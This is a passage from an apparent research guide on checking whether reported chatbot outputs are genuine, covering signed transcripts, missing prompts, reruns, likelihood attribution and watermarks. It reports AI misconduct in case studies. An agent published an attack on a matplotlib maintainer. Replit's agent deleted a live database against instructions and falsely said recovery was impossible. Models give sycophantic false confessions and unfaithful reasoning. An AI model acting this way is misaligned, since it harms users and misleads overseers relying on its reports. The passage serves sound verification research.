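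The provider's own record should be the most complete of the five. It can include the system prompt, the model that answered and the replies the user discarded. But outsiders see only what the company gives them. MINT Research notes that major findings in the Hugging Face investigation emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The investigators had far more access than most researchers get, but their earlier conclusions had still rested on partial records.

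### How courts obtain and check chat records

Courts can order people and companies to hand over records, and opposing parties have a strong incentive to point out fakes, so a screenshot is sometimes sufficient evidence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal heard a small claim from a passenger who had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The passenger submitted a screenshot in which the chatbot said customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow this for people who had already travelled.

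The passenger's screenshot of Air Canada's chatbot was convincing because the airline, which was best placed to dispute it, accepted it. One of its representatives had already conceded that the chatbot used "misleading words", and the airline didn't argue that the screenshot was fake. Its defence was partly that the passenger should have followed a link to the correct policy. The tribunal ruled for the passenger. Researchers can look for similar admissions, such as Google's acknowledgement of the AI Overview about eating rocks.

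When the parties dispute a record's authenticity, US federal courts require the side offering it to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the record is what that side claims. A witness can testify that they had the conversation, or an expert can certify that a copy's hash matches that of the data on a seized phone. The certified match doesn't show that the text on the phone came from a model.

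Courts can also order a provider to keep its records. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

Xing and colleagues examined three American cases, *Rinderknecht*, *Garcia* and *Raine*, and concluded that the authenticity of the chat records ultimately depends on traditional means: the seizure of devices, the assumption that nobody has tampered with the platform's logs, and later admissions. These can work well, particularly when the user and the company separately hold matching copies. If the copies differ, nothing in the text shows which side changed it.

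### Why text alone cannot prove its origin

A person can type anything that a model can write, so a text file of a conversation could be a faithful copy, an edited copy or a complete invention. A careful forger can make all three look alike. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation, so a file that a forger could produce as easily as a model can't show which of them wrote it.

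A hash doesn't help if the presenter calculates it, because they can hash an invented conversation as easily as a real one. Proof of origin requires something the presenter couldn't have made, such as a copy on a server they don't control or a digital signature from the company.

A digital signature is a code that software calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. If a company signed its model's replies, a user could prove to a stranger that a reply was genuine without access to the company's records.

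### A hash chain in three turns

Xing and colleagues propose a system of this kind called VCT, for Verifiable Conversation Transcript. It treats each question and its answer as a unit and calculates a hash for it:

hash = Hash(*previous hash* ‖ *Q* ‖ *A* ‖ *model settings* ‖ *file information* ‖ *time*)

*Q* is the user's question, *A* is the model's answer, and ‖ means the software joins the pieces end to end. For the first question, the previous hash is all zeros. The hashes form a chain because each includes the one before it, so a change to any turn affects all the later hashes.

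In a simplified version that is easy to check by hand, the "hash" of a turn is three times the previous hash plus the number of letters in the question and answer, keeping only the last two digits. Suppose the model outputs "I may have", and someone later deletes "may".

| Turn | Question | Answer | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the backup safe? | Yes. | 3 × 0 + 18 = 18 | 18 |
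| 2 | Did you delete it? | I may have. | 3 × 18 + 22 = 76 | 3 × 18 + 19 = 73 |
| 3 | Can you restore it? | No. | 3 × 76 + 17 = 245, so 45 | 3 × 73 + 17 = 236, so 36 |

The text of the third turn is the same, but its hash has changed from 45 to 36. If the company signed 45 when the conversation took place, the altered version fails the check. The forger can recalculate the whole chain and present 36 as the correct value, but can't produce the company's signature for it.

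The simplified hash would stay the same if "safe" were replaced with "gone", because both words have four letters. VCT's prototype uses SHA-256, for which no one knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

### From one conversation to a whole account

Users edit prompts and regenerate answers, so a single chain isn't enough for real chats. VCT gives each version its own branch and combines the branches' final hashes in a Merkle tree. The software hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash is left, the Merkle root. It combines the roots of all the user's conversations the same way into one root for the account. Changing a word in any branch of any conversation changes the account root.

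The tree also protects privacy, because the user can prove that a conversation belongs to the account by revealing only a few hashes along the path to the root, and none of the other chats. In the prototype's largest test, with 100 conversations, this proof was 256 bytes. If the user deletes a conversation, the system replaces its root with a dated deletion record, so evidence that the conversation existed remains after its text is gone.

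Both the user and the company sign the account root, so the company can't rewrite the history without the user's key, and neither can later deny having confirmed it. The user's devices also compare their signed roots, which can expose a company that shows one history to a phone and another to a laptop.

When a user shares part of a conversation, VCT builds a new chain from the selected turns, and both parties sign its last hash. The recipient can save a copy and check it even if the original chat later changes or disappears. This would fix two weaknesses of today's shared links, which can be updated or deleted.

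Xing and colleagues measured the system's speed and storage use on an ordinary computer. With 20 conversations and about 21 kilobytes of text per question and answer, adding a turn took roughly 9 milliseconds and merging changes from several devices took 58. Creating or checking a shared excerpt took about 1.5 milliseconds. The hashes, signatures and related data increased the conversations' storage by 0.9%. These times exclude the network, disk storage and the model itself, so a commercial service would take longer, but the calculations are fast enough for a chatbot.

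### What a signature would leave open

VCT is a prototype, and no major chatbot company appears to have deployed anything like it. Xing and colleagues state that existing platforms have no reliable way to verify what a model generated, in what context and when. The computing required doesn't explain the lack of deployment, but a company might hesitate because signatures would make it harder to dispute an embarrassing reply, and because users would have to look after a secret key. The design doesn't cover what happens if someone steals that key.

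*AEX* (2026) proposes signatures for API traffic, including requests that pass through intermediaries. According to the paper, a valid signature shows that a trusted issuer signed a particular pairing of request and output, but not that the answer is true or that the provider used a specific version of the model's weights. Signing could therefore settle whether the provider's system returned certain words and still leave doubt about which model wrote them.

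Signatures also can't stop a user from sharing only part of a conversation. In VCT the user chooses which turns to share, and the signatures protect those turns from later changes. An attacker could ask Claude to memorise a text in one turn, ask it to recite the text in the next, and share only the second turn. The company would be signing a genuine reply, but a reader wouldn't know why the model gave it.

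Even a complete signed conversation might lack part of the model's input. VCT's formula covers the question, the answer, the model settings, uploaded files and the time, but has no separate place for the system prompt, custom instructions or memory. A company could add these to the hash without publishing them, since it may not want to reveal its system prompt and the user may not want to reveal their stored memories. No one could then change the hidden text unnoticed, and a court could inspect it later. Until then, other readers would know only that the text had not changed.

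## Recovering missing prompts and checking the model's account of its own actions

Even if a company's records prove that a model wrote "Yes. I lied to you", a researcher still needs to know what the model was replying to. People who leave that out often don't realise it.

### How authentic words can mislead

The most obvious omission is the earlier part of the chat. Suppose the writer of the lease post had begun by typing "Pretend you're a crooked letting agent and stay in character". The model would then have been confessing in character, but a screenshot of the last exchange would look the same. Custom instructions and memory are easier to overlook because they can date from months earlier, so a user who says "I didn't set anything up" may be honestly mistaken.

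Regeneration can mislead even when the screenshot shows the whole chat. If a prompt produces a confession with probability *p*, the chance of getting at least one in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt produces a confession, is 2%, a user has about an 18% chance of getting at least one confession in ten attempts and about a 64% chance in 50. The user can then post the confession with the prompt that produced it, and the exchange will be real. Readers who don't know about the other attempts will probably mistake a rare reply for a typical one.

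A post may also name the wrong model. The best evidence of which model replied is the name in an API log, followed by the label in the app, the user's statement, and finally the model's own answer to "Which model are you?"

Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed the language model that scored the posts they collected to give lower scores to reports with unclear context or behaviour that prompting could explain. This removes some bad reports, but the model is given only the post, and a cropped screenshot may show no sign that a prompt is missing. They suggest contacting the person who made the report when a study needs more certainty.

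### What to request from the poster

The table lists what to ask for, and what a researcher should avoid claiming if the answer never comes.

| Request | What it can reveal | If it remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The chat from its first message, reloaded from the company's site | Role-play, orders and later corrections | Don't call the reply unprompted |
| The number of edits and regenerations, with any surviving versions | Whether the user picked the most striking reply | Don't call the reply typical |
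| Custom instructions, memory and project files from that day | Standing requests about tone or character | Don't attribute the tone to the model's default behaviour |
| The model label, app, date and time | Which model replied | Name the product only |
| For an agent, its configuration files, their edit history and its owner's messages | Who chose the task and the approach | Don't call the action autonomous |
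| Tool logs and the affected files | What the agent did | Treat the agent's account as a claim |

For each item, the coder can enter "seen", "described by the poster", "confirmed absent" or "unknown". It is important to keep the last two apart because a poster who never replies has not confirmed that memory was off.

The results should also include cases where the prompt is missing. Suppose a researcher has 200 screenshots of models confessing to lies. In 30 the user visibly demands the confession, in 20 the user asks a neutral question, and in 150 the prompt is missing. The share of confessions that nobody demanded could be from 10% (20 of 200) to 85% (170 of 200). Dropping the cases with missing prompts gives 40% (20 of 50), but that estimate assumes that users who cropped their prompts resemble users who didn't. This is doubtful, because a user who demanded a confession has more reason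 to crop.

### Selected excerpts in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes thousands of chats, increasing to more than 300 a day by April. Any complaint would have to select from a record that long.

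The complaint quotes many of ChatGPT's replies, summarises others, and adds interpretations, such as the statement that ChatGPT "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place". In one passage, Adam writes that he wants someone to find evidence of his plan and stop him. The complaint says ChatGPT urged him to keep his thoughts secret from his family, and quotes a reply telling him not to leave the evidence out. An ellipsis follows, and then "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The quoted words are alarming as they stand, but a reader can't tell whether the omitted words repeated the same advice or weakened the claim about secrecy by telling him to speak to a parent.

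In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 it added that the family wanted only a select portion to remain sealed. OpenAI's account that it filed the transcripts itself fits poorly with Xing and colleagues' description of the plaintiffs' records as complete.

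Both sides have also used counts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. The Washington Post analysed account data from the family's lawyers and found 74 warnings against suicide and 243 mentions of a particular method, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. The first two counts may differ because of their definitions, since a suggestion to call a friend might count as directing someone to help but not as a warning. The 243 mentions are also hard to interpret, because a warning can name the method.

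The full transcripts could show what the ellipsis replaced, how Adam phrased his requests, and whether the warnings came before or after the replies in the complaint. Good advice from ChatGPT on another day wouldn't make a dangerous reply safe. Establishing what caused his death would also require evidence about his life outside the chats.

Outsiders may be able to examine more records of this kind. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered the release of another user's chats in lawsuits against OpenAI.

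### The matplotlib agent

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. A 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh then appeared on the agent's blog. Anyone could read the post, so nobody disputed its wording, but it was unclear whether the agent had written it without being told to.

Shambaugh investigated in a series of posts beginning with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Activity records from GitHub, the site that hosts the code, showed the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours in. This pattern of activity is good evidence that software was running the account, but the owner could have sent an instruction at any point.

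The owner later came forward anonymously. In the statement published by The Shamblog, the owner said they sent the agent replies of five to ten words and did not review the attack before it appeared. The owner also released SOUL.md, the file of standing instructions that defines the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but also "Don't be an asshole". Nothing in it ordered an attack on anyone. Readers who have the file can see that the combative tone may have come partly from the instructions.

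A single copy of the file doesn't show who wrote those instructions, though an edit history could. The agent had permission to edit the file, and the owner did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. The Shamblog also warns that the owner may have invented the file. A version on the agent's blog matches it except for the last several lines, which are missing, but the owner could post there too, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

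The owner's statement also contains the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". It comes between two denials, so the owner almost certainly left out "not". A coder should keep the sentence as written and note the likely error. A program that extracted only this sentence would record the denial as an admission.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person wrote the post or prompted it in an ordinary chat. These numbers are one well-informed person's judgment, and they represent the evidence better than a single conclusion would. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave the case 8 out of 9, the highest score in their study. They wrote that the released prompt showed the agent had acted outside its owner's intentions, but that conclusion depends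 on the owner telling the truth.

Nobody can say which model wrote the attack. The owner had switched among several models from different companies, so the right code is "unknown".

Before the owner appeared, Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to own the agent to send him a unique key privately and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Other researchers can use this method to check that a source controls an account, although it doesn't verify the source's story. News coverage was a poor substitute for such checks. Ars Technica admitted that its article on the incident contained AI-generated quotations attributed to Shambaugh.

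### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and comment, opened in late January 2026. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents claiming consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and issuing manifestos against humanity.

Finding a post on the real Moltbook site did not prove that a model had written it. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was a model or a person with a script. The site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people. Anyone could also change existing posts until Wiz reported the problem and Moltbook fixed it.

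Even when a model wrote a post, its owner may have chosen the subject. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, some more strictly than others, so a hostile post may reflect the owner's wishes.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two using the times of posts. OpenClaw, the software that ran many of the agents, wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. Li reasoned that agents left alone would post at regular intervals and that people's prompts would break the pattern. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

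CoV = *s* / *m*

Here *m* is the average time between an account's posts and *s* is the standard deviation of those times, which measures how much they vary. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CoV of about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.2. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced.

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the autonomous group, 54.8% in the human-influenced group and 29.9% in between. Li also traced six viral themes to their earliest posts, and none came from a clearly autonomous account. Three began with accounts that posted irregularly. Li attributed a fourth theme, manifestos, to people, mainly because its share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after a 44-hour shutdown, but a fad can fade that quickly without anyone directing it.

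Timing is indirect evidence of authorship. A person can schedule their own text to appear every four hours, and an agent can post irregularly because of technical faults. Long interruptions also distort the CoV. If an agent's posts were exactly four hours apart for nine gaps and 48 hours apart for a tenth, the CoV would be about 1.6, so the calculation has to exclude outages.

Li's checks give the method limited support. Promotional wording and the characteristics of owners' accounts had no significant association with timing. Li therefore relied mainly on the shutdown, after which agents had to log in again. The paper gives two general descriptions of the restart that can't both be right. In one part, Li reports that human-influenced agents returned first, making up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours. In another, Li says that scheduled agents resumed before people re-engaged.

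The method can identify accounts worth investigating, but it can't establish who wrote a particular post. Li's paper also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who took a more direct approach and found that several viral screenshots could be traced to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

The Shamblog later cited the Tsinghua University study as estimating that 54% of Moltbook activity came from "humans masquerading as bots". Li's 54.8% is the share of classified accounts with irregular timing, but those accounts could include real agents that their owners sometimes prompted. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which is based on 61 days of Moltbook data, states that the data can't show whether a given agent was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one.

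Researchers can also question owners and their agents. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), interviewers asked owners to describe their agents' latest posts, then had the owners ask the agents questions, including what the agents had decided on their own. A researcher could check the owners' answers against their configuration files and messages. The agents' answers need the same check, because a model can be wrong about what influenced it.

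### Why leading questions produce confessions

When a post says that an AI "admitted" lying, the verbatim record shows only that the model wrote an admission. The word "admitted" implies that the model did lie. A coder should record "the model wrote that it lied" and investigate separately whether it did.

The question "Why did you lie about page 11?" assumes the model lied. A model generates a likely reply to the text it is given, and an apology or explanation is a likely reply to an accusation. Training can strengthen this tendency, because companies adjust models using people's ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them.

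*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested how models respond when their answers are challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. At that rate, a confession is almost no evidence of a mistake. Even if the model also confessed to every real mistake, someone who started with even odds that it was wrong should raise the probability only from 50% to about 50.5%. Current models may resist this challenge better, but a researcher would have to measure how often they confess falsely before relying on their confessions.

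The model may also lack the information it needs to answer. In the lease example, the software might have recorded whether it passed page 11 to the model. If that record is no longer in the conversation when the user asks two days later, the model can't consult it but can still generate a fluent account of having skipped the page.

A neutral request such as "List the files you opened, and say where each one is recorded" doesn't imply that the model did anything wrong. The researcher can check the answer, which may still be wrong.

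### How well models explain their own behaviour

Researchers can test a model's explanation when they know what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

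Other 2025 research found evidence that models have a real but unreliable ability to report their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic altered a model's internal activity to represent a concept, then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. Recognising an inserted concept is also a different task from explaining why a file disappeared.

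Training can make confessions more useful. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) had a model write a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions, and rewarded that report only for honesty. Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke the instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This result doesn't show that a confession is reliable when a user gets it by accusing an ordinary chatbot, because that confession doesn't come from the same procedure.

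In a 2026 GitHub comment quoted by The Shamblog, the matplotlib agent wrote that after the incident it had received guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". But it named the source of this guidance as "MJ", its own name, and appeared to say that it had deployed itself. The owner remembered saying only "you should act more professional". Both accounts place the guidance after the attack, but they differ on its wording. Only the messages between the owner and the agent would show what the owner wrote.

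### Checking claims about actions

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted a live database, despite instructions to make no changes. Lemkin posted the agent's replies on X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite the case as an incident first reported on X that forced Replit to update its agent.

The agent's statements included a confession, a prediction and a motive, and each needs a different check.

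| What the agent wrote | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the database | Inspect the database and the command log | Correct |
| A rollback could not restore the data | Try the rollback | Wrong: Lemkin tried it and recovered the data |
| It had "panicked" | No file or log can confirm this | Unverified |

The correct confession made the claim about recovery more believable, because an agent that admits to a disaster seems to be telling the whole truth. If Lemkin had accepted both statements, he might have abandoned data he could restore. The model's remark about panic may be useful to a study of how models describe themselves, but it doesn't establish what caused the deletion.

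The general rule is to check claims about actions against files, commit histories and tool logs. A commit history, the list of saved changes to a project's code, can show what changed and which account saved the change, but a user can rewrite it or set false dates on their own computer. The hosting site's record of when it received each change is harder to alter. Tool logs still need checking against the files. For the lease, a log of which pages the software sent to the model would be far better evidence than any apology.

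The researcher should copy these records before asking the agent to explain or repair anything. An agent that can edit files may overwrite the evidence while carrying out the request.

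## Testing a reported output by asking the model again

When no log survives, or the user won't share it, a researcher can still give the model the same prompt and see how it responds. Google recommended this to people who doubted the AI Overview screenshots. Anyone can easily do this, but a single attempt proves very little, whether or not it reproduces the reported output.

### Designing a rerun

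The lease post suits a rerun, since the model supposedly claimed to have read all 14 pages but missed the exit fee on page 11. A researcher could test this as follows:

1. Recover the prompt and the rest of the model's input, as far as the poster can supply them. If the lease is private, write a 14-page substitute with a similar fee on page 11.
2. Fix the model version and settings, and start a new conversation for every trial.
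3. Write several versions of the question, because the poster may not remember the original exactly.
4. Decide what will count as a match, and write the rule down.
5. Choose the number of trials, then run all of them.
6. Report every trial, with the prompts, the dates and the misses.

For the lease, a match might be any reply that omits the exit fee and claims to cover the whole document. A reply that omits the fee without making that claim is a different failure and should be counted separately. Someone who defines a match only after reading the replies can nearly always find a reply that resembles the post. Stopping at the first match creates a similar problem, since "I reproduced it" could mean one success in two attempts or one in 200.

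Web search should be off unless the user had it on. A model that can search may find the viral post and repeat it, and a model trained after the post appeared may have learned from it.

Some claims also need a comparison. To test the reported confession "Yes. I lied to you", the researcher could make the same accusation in conversations where the model had correctly pointed out the fee, and count how often it confesses anyway.

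### Repeating the words and repeating the behaviour

The probability that a model generates a particular reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If these average 0.7 (strictly, their geometric mean), a given 200-token reply has a probability of:

0.7²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 / 10³¹

No realistic number of trials would produce that reply again, even if the user copied it perfectly, so exact repetition is the wrong test for anything longer than a sentence or two. Setting the temperature to 0 makes repetition more likely, but it also changes the conditions, because the user's app probably sampled at random.

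But a researcher learns little from reproducing a very short reply exactly, because the model might produce it in many conversations. "Yes. I lied to you." is about seven tokens long, and at the same average its probability is about 8%.

The researcher should usually test the behaviour instead, defined as narrowly as the claim requires. "The model overlooked a fee" is broad, and almost any model will sometimes do it. "The model claimed to have read pages that the software never gave it" is narrower, but a rerun can test it only if the researcher can see which pages the software passed on.

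### When the behaviour doesn't appear

By the same reasoning as for regenerated replies, a behaviour with probability *p* has this chance of never appearing in *n* independent trials:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| True rate | No match in 20 trials | No match in 300 trials | No match in 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 74% | 5% |
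| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 97% | 74% |

The 5% entries imply that if *n* trials produce no match, the researcher can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 trials the limit is 1%, because a behaviour at least that common would produce no match in no more than about 5% of such experiments.

A limit of 1% does not rule out a serious problem. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 1,000 times in ten million, but the researcher would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

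The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. If a researcher spreads 300 trials over ten versions of the question, but only one version in 20 triggers the behaviour, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten will trigger it. In that case, more trials with the same ten won't help. Testing more wordings is often more useful than repeating the same ones.

If there are matches, the researcher should report a range. Three matches in 300 is a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. This estimate applies only to the test prompts, and the rate among all users could differ because they ask other things.

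### When it does: the bromide case

A successful rerun shows that a model can produce the behaviour, but not that it did so in the reported conversation. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, provides an example. Its patient, a 60-year-old man with bromide poisoning, arrived at an emergency department afraid that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was unhealthy, and had tried to eliminate chloride from his diet by replacing the salt with sodium bromide bought online for three months. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

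The man said he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. The case report adds "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", and a reader can't tell whether that qualification came from ChatGPT, the patient or the doctors. Eichenberger and colleagues had no chat log, but they thought he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, based on the timing.

"A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence" reports that its authors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts.

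This makes the man's story more plausible, because it shows that bromide could come up in answer to a simple question. But the question, as the doctors describe it, doesn't mention food, and bromide is a reasonable answer to a question about chemistry. If the man asked about his diet, he might have received a warning and ignored it, or received worse advice than the doctors did. According to the case report, nobody will ever know for certain what he read.

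Some coverage claimed more than the man's account or the rerun establishes. Newser's *Maybe Don't Use ChatGPT for Health Advice* (2025) stated that he "was likely advised" that sodium bromide was an alternative to table salt. OpenAI's response didn't settle whether ChatGPT gave that advice. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson referred the reporter to the company's terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions.

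A fuller test would have used at least three questions: what can replace chloride, what can replace table salt, and what someone removing chloride from their diet could use instead. By asking each one 300 times, the doctors could have counted how often ChatGPT named bromide, suggested eating it and warned against it. If it had often named bromide in answer to the first question but never suggested eating it, a misunderstanding by the patient would have become the more likely explanation, though not a certain one.

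Reproducing a reported output is weaker evidence that the report is genuine if false reports would often pass the same test. Suppose researchers can reproduce 90% of genuine reports but also 60% of invented ones, because people invent replies that sound like the model. If a report had even odds of being genuine before the test, reproducing it raises the probability only to 60%. Reproducing an odd detail is stronger evidence. If the post quotes a court case that doesn't exist, and the model keeps citing the same case, a forger is unlikely to have guessed it. But the forger could have got the case from the model, so the match doesn't prove that the reported conversation is genuine.

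### Models that have changed or disappeared

A rerun becomes less informative as time passes. OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT with a newer model in July 2024, so readers of the bromide report in August 2025 could no longer repeat the test in the app. Testing a newer model is a poor substitute, especially after a case has been publicized. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that OpenAI said in 2025 it was working to train its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. If ChatGPT now warns against bromide every time, this training could be the reason, and the warnings aren't evidence of what an earlier model said.

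Companies may keep a model available through the API after removing it from the app, but eventually they tend to withdraw it there too. After that, outsiders can't run the test. If a model has open weights, meaning the company has published the numbers that define it, anyone who has saved a copy can keep running it.

Silent updates are harder to notice than retirement. Some API names always point to the company's latest version, so a researcher should choose a dated version where one exists. Researchers can also test whether a model has changed. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes two methods. LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. Model equality testing sends the same requests to an API and a reference model and compares the distributions of their replies. A researcher without a reference model can save a few hundred replies to a fixed set of prompts and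 rerun the prompts each month. This can reveal later changes, but not what the model was like before the first run.

The API may also lack features that mattered in the original conversation, such as the app's system prompt, memory and automatic switching between models. In the lease example, if the fault lay in the software that extracts text from a PDF, a researcher who pasted the text into an API request would never see the failure, however many trials they ran. The way the software picks tokens can also differ. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI adds hidden statistical marks to ChatGPT's text in the EU, whereas API customers have to request them.

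The best compromise is to run a few dozen trials in the app and several hundred through the API, and to report them separately. If the results differ, the app trials are closer to what the user experienced. If the model is no longer available, the result is "not testable" rather than "not reproduced".

### Calculating how likely a text is under a model

Reruns can't show whether a model wrote the particular words in a post. A more direct approach is to calculate how probable the model would have found those words. With open weights, software can feed the text through the model and record the probability of each token given the ones before it. The usual summary is the text's average surprise, which researchers call log-perplexity:

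average surprise = −(1 / *N*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)

*N* is the number of tokens, and Σ means adding the results for all of them. If every token has a probability of 0.7, the average surprise is about 0.36.

Low surprise alone doesn't show that the model wrote the text, because a cliché is predictable whoever writes it. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, therefore compare the surprise with the amount expected if the model were choosing the tokens. If the two are close enough, the test attributes the text to the model.

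They tried this on 300-token texts from four open models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen. The test wrongly attributed text to a given model at most 2% of the time. It missed at most 4% of a model's own texts, except for Llama 3, where it missed 10% of encyclopedia-style texts and 14% of news texts, probably because Llama 2 is so similar. A researcher who wants to know which version of a model replied also has to distinguish between closely related models, which is harder.

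Human writing was usually easier to rule out. With false alarms limited to 1%, the test identified between 72% and 100% of model texts, depending on the model and the type of writing. It did worst on factual paragraphs, where people and models tend to write similar things. In most cases, 30 to 150 tokens were enough to get within two percentage points of the 150-token result. The mathematical guarantee requires more text, about 506 tokens to keep both kinds of error below 1% under one assumption about how much the sources differ.

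In these experiments, the test included the opening words that each model had continued. A post often omits the prompt, and without it the calculation can be badly wrong. "Arr, the lease be cursed" is very unlikely on its own but fairly likely after an instruction to talk like a pirate. The test also can't distinguish a spontaneous confession from one the model wrote in a role-play.

Closed models can be harder to test because their APIs don't always provide token probabilities. Radvand and colleagues note that some APIs from OpenAI, Cohere and Google provide them, but Anthropic's Claude API doesn't. A researcher can estimate a token's missing probability by giving the model the preceding text many times and counting how often that token comes next. In a test on an open model, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) found that these estimates correlated with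 the true values at 0.71 after one sample, 0.85 after four and 0.92 after 16.

Rare tokens cause most of the trouble. If a token has a probability of 1%, there is an 85% chance that 16 samples won't include it. The estimate is then zero, and a single zero makes the whole text look impossible. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) smooths the estimates so that a word can receive some probability without an exact match.

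Sampling also takes a lot of computation. At 1,000 samples per token, a 200-token reply requires 200,000 samples. At that rate, and with false alarms again limited to 1%, Radvand and colleagues caught 24% of Qwen's factual texts, compared with 52% when they used exact probabilities. Ten samples per token were enough to catch all of Qwen's stories.

A researcher who has collected many texts can test whether most of them came from one model, which is easier than attributing a single text. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) describes Anubis, which does this. It worked well with about 1,000 samples of computer code, provided the task was to tell sets mostly written by the model from sets with very few samples by it. Anubis could help with a large archive of supposed outputs, but not with one disputed screenshot.

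### Watermarks in text

A watermark makes attribution easier by adding a pattern to the text. In one common design, the decoder uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into favoured and other tokens at each step, then picks favoured tokens slightly more often. Someone with the key can count the favoured tokens, which should make up about 50% of ordinary text if half the vocabulary is favoured.

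Longer texts can provide much stronger evidence. If 64% of the tokens in a 50-token text are favoured, that is 32 tokens, and ordinary writing would reach that number by chance about 3% of the time. In a 200-token text, 64% is 128 tokens, which ordinary writing would reach by chance only about once in 20,000 texts. "Yes. I lied to you." is too short to ever provide convincing evidence, because all seven of its tokens would be favoured by chance once in 128 times.

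Watermarks have become more common because the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark generated text in a form that software can detect. Anthropic says that Claude models launched in the EU on or after August 2, 2026 mark their text from launch, wherever people use them. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Most older posts will therefore contain no watermark, and neither will many recent ones from ChatGPT users outside the EU. The absence of a mark doesn't mean that a person wrote the text (Southern, 2026, *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*).

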